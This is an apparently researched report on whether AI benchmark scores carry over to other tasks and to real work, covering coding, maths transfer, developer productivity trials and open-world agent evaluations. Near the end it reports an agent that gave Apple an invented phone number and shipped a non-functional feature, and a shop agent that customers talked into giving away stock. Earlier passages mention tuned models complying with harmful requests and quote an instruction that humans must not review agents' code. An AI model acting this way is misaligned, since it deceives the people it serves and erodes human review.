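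Across the three Django tasks, 47% of the cases in which a tuned model failed and its base model succeeded involved formatting or indentation. For example, SWE-agent-LM-7B often wrapped its code in tags that it had learned to use as an agent but that the Django test couldn't read. The other 53% were mistakes in the code itself.

Results also depend on the harness, the software that runs the model as an agent. Shibaev and colleagues tested SWE-agent-LM-7B on the generation task in the harness it was tuned for, with a limit of ten steps. It solved 24.5% of the problems, while its base model solved none. The 32-billion-parameter version solved 39.6%, compared with 8.6% for its base model. So the tuning helped with a new task, provided that the harness stayed the same. But both base models did far better without the harness. The larger tuned model needed a limit of 75 steps to reach 63.5%, which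 is about what its base model scored with a single direct answer.

The researchers also tuned the two Qwen2.5-Coder models on each Django task separately. The models always improved on the task they were tuned on, by 5 to 23 points, but got worse in 13 of 18 comparisons on the other tasks and LiveCodeBench. Tuning the larger model on completion raised its completion score by 14.5 points and lowered its repair score by 22.8. Sharing a code base was evidently not enough for gains on one Django task to transfer to the others.

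These results are strong evidence that a higher SWE-bench score after narrow tuning does not establish general programming ability. They are weaker evidence about leading models. The tuned models are fairly old and started from low SWE-bench scores, and the main tests used no agent harness. The researchers also always used greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next token each time and so shows only one of a model's possible answers.

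Broader improvements between generations of commercial models carried over better, though progress could still be uneven. GPT-5 beat GPT-4.1 by 8 points on generation, 13 on completion and 18 on repair. Gemini 3 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 27 points on completion but did 7 points worse on repair. Scores can therefore share a common factor across benchmarks and still differ greatly on a particular task.

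### From mathematics to other fields

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. One learned to imitate correct worked solutions from a larger model (supervised fine-tuning). The other learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for the right answer.

| Test | Base model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
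|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| CoQA (conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| HaluEval (recognising hallucinations) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

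Reinforcement learning improved every score. Imitation helped almost as much with mathematics but made the model worse at programming and much worse at following instructions. Huan and colleagues found a similar contrast among more than 20 public models.

Some of these changes are too large to reflect knowledge alone. HaluEval questions require a yes-or-no judgement, so guessing should score about 50%. A score of 2.3% suggests that the model had stopped answering in the required form. On the planning test, both versions gained more than 50 points after training only on mathematics, perhaps because they had started answering in the required form.

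The planning test also largely determines the paper's summary measure, which divides the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics. For reinforcement learning, the paper reports a value of 79.6% on the other reasoning tests. The planning score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%, a relative gain of 511%. Without the planning test, the published scores give a value of about 15%.

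Huan and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning preserves other abilities because it changes the model less than imitation does. The model's output probabilities did stay closer to those of the base model after reinforcement learning. The evidence from internal activations is less convincing, because on tests that require little reasoning the average shift was similar after reinforcement learning (36.9) and imitation (38.2), yet the scores were very different.

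Transfer also varies between fields. According to *Breaking Barriers* (2025), models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming or both improved by an average of 11.08% in mathematics and 5.82% in programming, but declined by 0.27% on tasks that depend heavily on knowledge. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on mathematics helped with puzzles but often harmed programming. In *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025), reinforcement learning on mathematics harmed performance outside mathematics less than training by imitation did, but the gains there were limited.

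Mathematics scores seem especially easy to raise by training on something else. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base separately on mathematics, science, logic and puzzles. The model's MATH-500 score rose by about 20 points in every case, whereas its logic and puzzle scores rose mainly after training in those fields. Almost any training may bring out mathematical ability that these models already have, since even rewards assigned by coin flip greatly raised another Qwen model's MATH-500 score. Transfer from science and logic to mathematics is another possible explanation.

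### Conditions for wider gains

Imitation can produce broad gains too if training lasts long enough. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 worked solutions with long reasoning. After one pass through the data, they saw the same weak transfer as Huan and colleagues. After eight passes, the model's scores had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% in programming, from 44.1% to 63.3% in science and from 64.2% to 68.9% in following instructions.

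Scores outside mathematics often fell before they recovered, so a team that stopped training early could wrongly conclude that imitation does lasting harm. Repetition helped even when the number of training steps stayed the same. Eight passes through about 2,500 solutions led to a science score of 59.9%, compared with 46.8% after one pass through the full set. However, the most aggressive training schedule eventually lowered all scores, including those in mathematics.

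The quality of the solutions mattered as much as the amount of training. Training on NuminaMath, a weaker set of solutions, lowered the programming score to 20.4%. Training on long solutions to Countdown, a simple arithmetic game, raised it to 43.8% and the science score to 53.0%. Countdown involves no programming or science, so Ren and colleagues suggest that the model learned general procedures, such as checking a step and backtracking after a mistake.

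A model also has to be strong enough to learn these procedures. The same training on mathematics raised the programming score of the smaller Qwen3-8B-Base by only 1.9 points. The weakest models gained little or got worse even at mathematics, and tended to write longer answers without reasoning better. Training on long worked solutions also made the stronger models more likely to comply with harmful requests, sometimes after reasoning that the answer would serve an educational purpose.

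Part of reinforcement learning's apparent advantage over imitation comes from the amount of data. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that reinforcement learning usually learns from many attempts at each problem, while imitation often learns from only one solution. In their tests on Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the average score on 12 tests in other fields from 33.8 to 43.8. Imitating one solution per problem did worse, but imitating about 138,000 attempts, as many as reinforcement learning had used, did about as well. The larger set included more of the rare solution methods, which helped with questions in other fields.

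A mixture with 90% of attempts from the model trained by reinforcement learning and 10% from a larger model did better still. Most of the best data therefore came from a model already trained by reinforcement learning, so this result doesn't make reinforcement learning unnecessary.

Three tests with low starting scores account for about 8 points of the 10-point average gain. Scores on the other nine rose by less than 3 points on average. On one of the three, MMLU-Pro, the base model scored 9.2%, roughly what guessing among ten options would give, and reinforcement learning raised this to 45.7%. The model may have reasoned better, or it may only have started giving answers that the scoring program could read. Counting unreadable answers separately, as Shibaev and colleagues did for Django, would help show which happened.

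## Whether gains carry over to real work

Most of the tests described so far give a model a complete question and mark its answer by a fixed rule. Real work often starts with finding out what a customer wants and ends with colleagues reviewing the result. The job may last for weeks, and a mistake may have far worse consequences than a lost point. People also usually work alongside the AI system and correct it as they go.

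These differences help explain why a model with a respectable score may not save its user any time. Suppose a task would take a developer 60 minutes. A model drafts a solution in 10 minutes, the developer takes 15 to check it, and if it's wrong the developer starts again from scratch. If the draft is right with probability p, then

average time in minutes = 10 + 15 + 60(1 − p)

The model saves time only if p, the probability that it is right, is above about 0.42. At p = 0.4 the task takes 61 minutes on average, and at p = 0.8 it takes 37. But if the code is hard to follow and checking takes 40 minutes, the threshold rises to 0.83, and a model that is right 80% of the time makes the developer slightly slower. A benchmark score is at best an estimate of p, and doesn't measure how long checking takes or how much harm an undetected error would do.

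Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, collected 28 cases in which AI systems did well on standard measures but disappointed in use. One was a widely used hospital model for predicting sepsis, which did well in its developer's validation but in use missed 67% of cases while raising alerts for 18% of patients. They attribute such failures to convenient measures that stand in for the real goal, short-term results mistaken for lasting ability, and averages that hide failures among particular groups. Because they were looking for failures, their collection can't show how common these are. Some of the systems, including the sepsis model, also aren't generative AI.

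### Code that passes the tests but not the review

OpenAI's audit found faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark also leaves out review by another person, an important step in most software projects. METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written solutions to problems from the benchmark, without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one. The solutions came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

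The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human solutions, all of which the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68. For example, a model with 34% approval gets an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, approval rates averaged 24 points below the benchmark scores, and the maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests. They faulted some only for poor style, but others broke unrelated code or didn't solve the problem. METR had asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

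METR's error bars understate the uncertainty in the size of the gap because they leave out the uncertainty in the human baseline. With 47 human solutions, the 68% baseline has a margin of about 13 points, so the adjusted score of 50% could be anywhere from 42% to 62%. The human solutions had already been reviewed once, while each model had a single attempt and no feedback, so METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code. Better instructions or one round of comments might have fixed many of the problems.

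There is only weak evidence that the gap between benchmark scores and approval rates is growing. Across all five models, benchmark scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than approval rates. When METR kept only the models that had led the field at release, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

### Trials with experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) directly measured whether AI tools save time. The researchers, at METR, recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

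Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw difference was 34%, but the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder, and the researchers corrected for this using the developers' forecasts. Before the trial, the developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%. Afterwards, they still believed AI had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a reduction of 39%, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

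The trial is therefore also evidence against relying on people's impressions of their own productivity. METR still runs surveys because they are cheap, but warns that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. Counting lines of code is no more reliable. In the trial, when developers could use AI, they wrote 47% more lines for each hour a task was forecast to take, yet they took longer to finish.

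Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, knew their projects very well, and worked on code bases that averaged over a million lines. The AI tools were unreliable, with developers accepting fewer than 44% of their suggestions, and had no access to unwritten knowledge about the projects. Someone who knows a project well also works faster without AI, so AI drafts have to be right more often to be worth checking. The researchers say AI might substantially speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

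METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For ten developers from the first trial, AI reduced the time tasks took by an estimated 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

METR considers these results unreliable because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to record their time.

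Suppose AI halves the time a developer needs for half of their tasks and makes no difference to the rest, and all the tasks would take equally long without AI. AI then saves 25% of the developer's time, but the trial will find no saving if the developer holds back the tasks that AI speeds up. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates and has grown since early 2025. An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), puts the speedup at about 20%, using assumptions the analyst chose to favour a high figure.

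### More code, fewer extra releases

Company records cover far more work than a trial can, but nobody assigns the AI tools at random. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year. The measure of output was merged pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project has accepted. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

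| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer rose 2.09-fold, but some of that rise might have happened without AI. Hao He and colleagues compared each developer's output with their own earlier output and with that month's output from coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed. Their preferred estimate is a 1.46-fold increase at the level of AI use reached in April 2026. About 12% came when a developer first used AI, and the rest grew with continued use. Some of that later growth may not be due to AI, since developers who are busy for other reasons may also use it more.

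The preferred comparison gives an average increase of about 22% over all the months since each developer started using AI. Two other methods, which compare developers only with colleagues who had not yet started, give 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. The researchers argue that these methods wrongly attribute gains from growing AI use to general changes over time.

Pull requests became larger, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes grew fastest. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and only 12% in older ones, where it was not statistically significant. That fits the first METR trial, in which experienced developers worked on large, mature projects. The company set no limits on AI spending, so He and colleagues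 treat the result as an upper bound for the industry.

Reviewers took on the extra work. Each handled about twice as many pull requests and increasingly approved them without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But the reversal rate doesn't measure slow damage, such as code that is hard to maintain, and people were looking less closely for faults.

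In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined the public activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, with records of their AI use, and compared developers who adopted AI with similar ones who hadn't. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total increase to 140%, and autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50% and the number of releases by 30%. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

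Quartz (2026) reports a 741% rise in lines of code from the latest tools, but only a 20% rise in releases.

The researchers explain it by human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In the standard formula for combining two such inputs, with equal weights and both starting at 1,

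output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the AI's contribution and H is the human one. If A rises to 2.8 and H stays at 1, output rises by only 24%. Even an unlimited A would raise it by no more than 26%, because people still have to decide what to build, review it and release it. The equal weights are only for illustration, but the limit follows from the low elasticity whatever the weights.

Some of the missing output may be hard to count. Releases can become larger instead of more frequent, and a program someone writes for their own use adds nothing to app downloads. Developers may also adopt AI just as they start an unusually busy project, which would make the 180% figure too high. Matching can't fully correct for this.

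Studies disagree about who benefits. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that, among about 160,000 developers, less experienced programmers used AI more but the productivity gains went to experienced ones. A study by He and colleagues found no significant difference between levels of seniority among engineers.

The evidence on quality is also mixed. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) found no broad decline in open-source projects after they adopted AI. Bug fixes made up a larger share of commits, apparently because total commits had fallen. Scientific American reports that low-quality AI submissions are taking up maintainers' time on some projects. Companies haven't agreed on a solution. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes StrongDM's instruction to its agents, "Code must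 not be reviewed by humans", while other developers insist that a person must approve every change.

### Research problems without known answers

The gap between benchmark scores and results on real problems is especially wide in mathematics. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of research-level problems with known answers. Epoch's fixed-budget run on 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős produced solutions to 2.

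Open problems are harder by selection, because the ones that mathematicians could solve are no longer open, so a low success rate on them doesn't mean that nearly all of the ability measured by FrontierMath disappears in real research. If mathematicians have solved 900 of 1,000 problems, a model might solve 95% of those 900 and still fail on almost all of the remaining 100. A fairer test of transfer would use new research questions about as hard as the benchmark's. A fixed budget also limits what a model can try, so the run doesn't establish the most it could achieve. Even a low success rate on open problems can be valuable, because each correct solution is new knowledge, whereas the answers to benchmark problems are already known to their authors.

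Research in most fields also requires choosing what to test and deciding what the results mean. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Coding benchmarks mostly test engineering, which was the part that went well. Two papers are a very small sample, though, and researchers who have already answered a question may be reluctant to accept a different approach.

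### Novices in a biology laboratory

Language models do well on written biology tests, but laboratory work also requires manual skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of virology tasks using either language models and the internet or the internet alone. On the main measure, 5.2% of those with language models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

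Those percentages represent about nine people in total, so the trial could only have detected a very large effect on the main measure. The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, the success rates were 68.8% with language models and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a moderate reduction in success to a more than twofold increase.

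The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence that they gave no help. It is even weaker evidence about models released since.

### Where benchmarks understate usefulness

People's behaviour suggests that AI tools are often useful. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reports that after coding agents arrived in February 2025, growth in new software packages rose to 23% on PyPI (for Python) and to 123% on crates.io (for Rust). GitHub now has about 1.1 million public AGENTS.md files, which contain instructions for coding agents.

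None of this measures useful output. According to the paper, spam and changes in the registries' rules could also have raised the package counts. The developers in Becker and colleagues' study liked tools that slowed them down. Still, a benchmark score can't show whether people will find uses for an unreliable system, for example by giving it only tasks that are easy to check.

Large projects are stronger evidence, because they show that agents can do work far beyond the scale of most benchmarks. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, survey ten evaluations, including these three:

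| Project | Time and cost | Result | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler, by Anthropic | 2 weeks, about $20,000 | Passed 99% of a demanding test suite and compiled the Linux kernel | Inefficient output; beyond about 100,000 lines, bug fixes broke existing features |
| Web browser engine, by Cursor | 1 week, $10,000 to $50,000 | Displayed real websites | Far from production quality |
| Version of the Next.js web framework, by Cloudflare | About 1 week, $1,100 | Covered 94% of the original's programming interface, with builds 4.4 times as fast | People worked closely with the agent |

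Spending $20,000 on each task would be too expensive for a benchmark with hundreds of tasks. Benchmark scores can also reflect failures that have little to do with ability, such as when an agent stops at a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors. A person could solve it in seconds and let the agent continue.

But like benchmark tasks, these projects didn't require the agents to find out what anyone wanted, because a compiler and a web framework have detailed specifications or existing versions to copy. The surveyed reports also often come only from the people who ran the projects, with little independent checking. Elsewhere in the survey, agents did badly at much simpler work. One playing Pokémon was stuck in a cave for about 80 hours, and another running a small shop let customers talk it into giving away stock.

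### Open-world evaluations

Kapoor and colleagues propose making such projects a regular form of testing. In an open-world evaluation, an agent attempts one or a few long tasks, usually in a real setting. People may help it past obstacles the evaluation isn't meant to measure, and experts read the record of what the agent did instead of relying on a score. The aim is to learn what an agent can achieve under good conditions, as an early warning of what may soon be common.

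In their first test, the researchers asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 to write a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They kept the programming easy because they wanted to know whether the agent could obtain certificates, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and deal with the review. The agent submitted a breathing-exercise app after about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later.

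The agent needed help five times. Four of these were due to Apple's rules, the researchers' own safeguards or a software crash, and the agent caused only one, by losing track of login details it already had. A fully automatic benchmark might have counted any of the five as a failure.

Reading the record also revealed faults that a pass mark alone would have hidden. The agent gave Apple an invented phone number instead of asking for a real one, and the app has a sound switch that does nothing. The test cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on building and submitting the app. The rest went on checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through the test, the agent, without being prompted, found a cheaper way to check, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

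Kapoor and colleagues recommend stating beforehand what a test is meant to measure, recording every human intervention, reporting the cost and publishing the full record. These steps make a result easier to judge but not to repeat, because Apple's reviewers may respond differently next time. Someone must also judge whether a crash counts against the agent.

A single success also gives little information about reliability, because an agent that fails 80% of the time could still pass a one-off test. Evaluators would need about 39 runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 50% and 80%. At $1,000 a run, comparing two agents on one task would cost nearly $80,000 and send Apple 78 apps to review. Repeating the test with next year's models wouldn't give a clean comparison either, because a newer agent could look up the published record of the first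 attempt.
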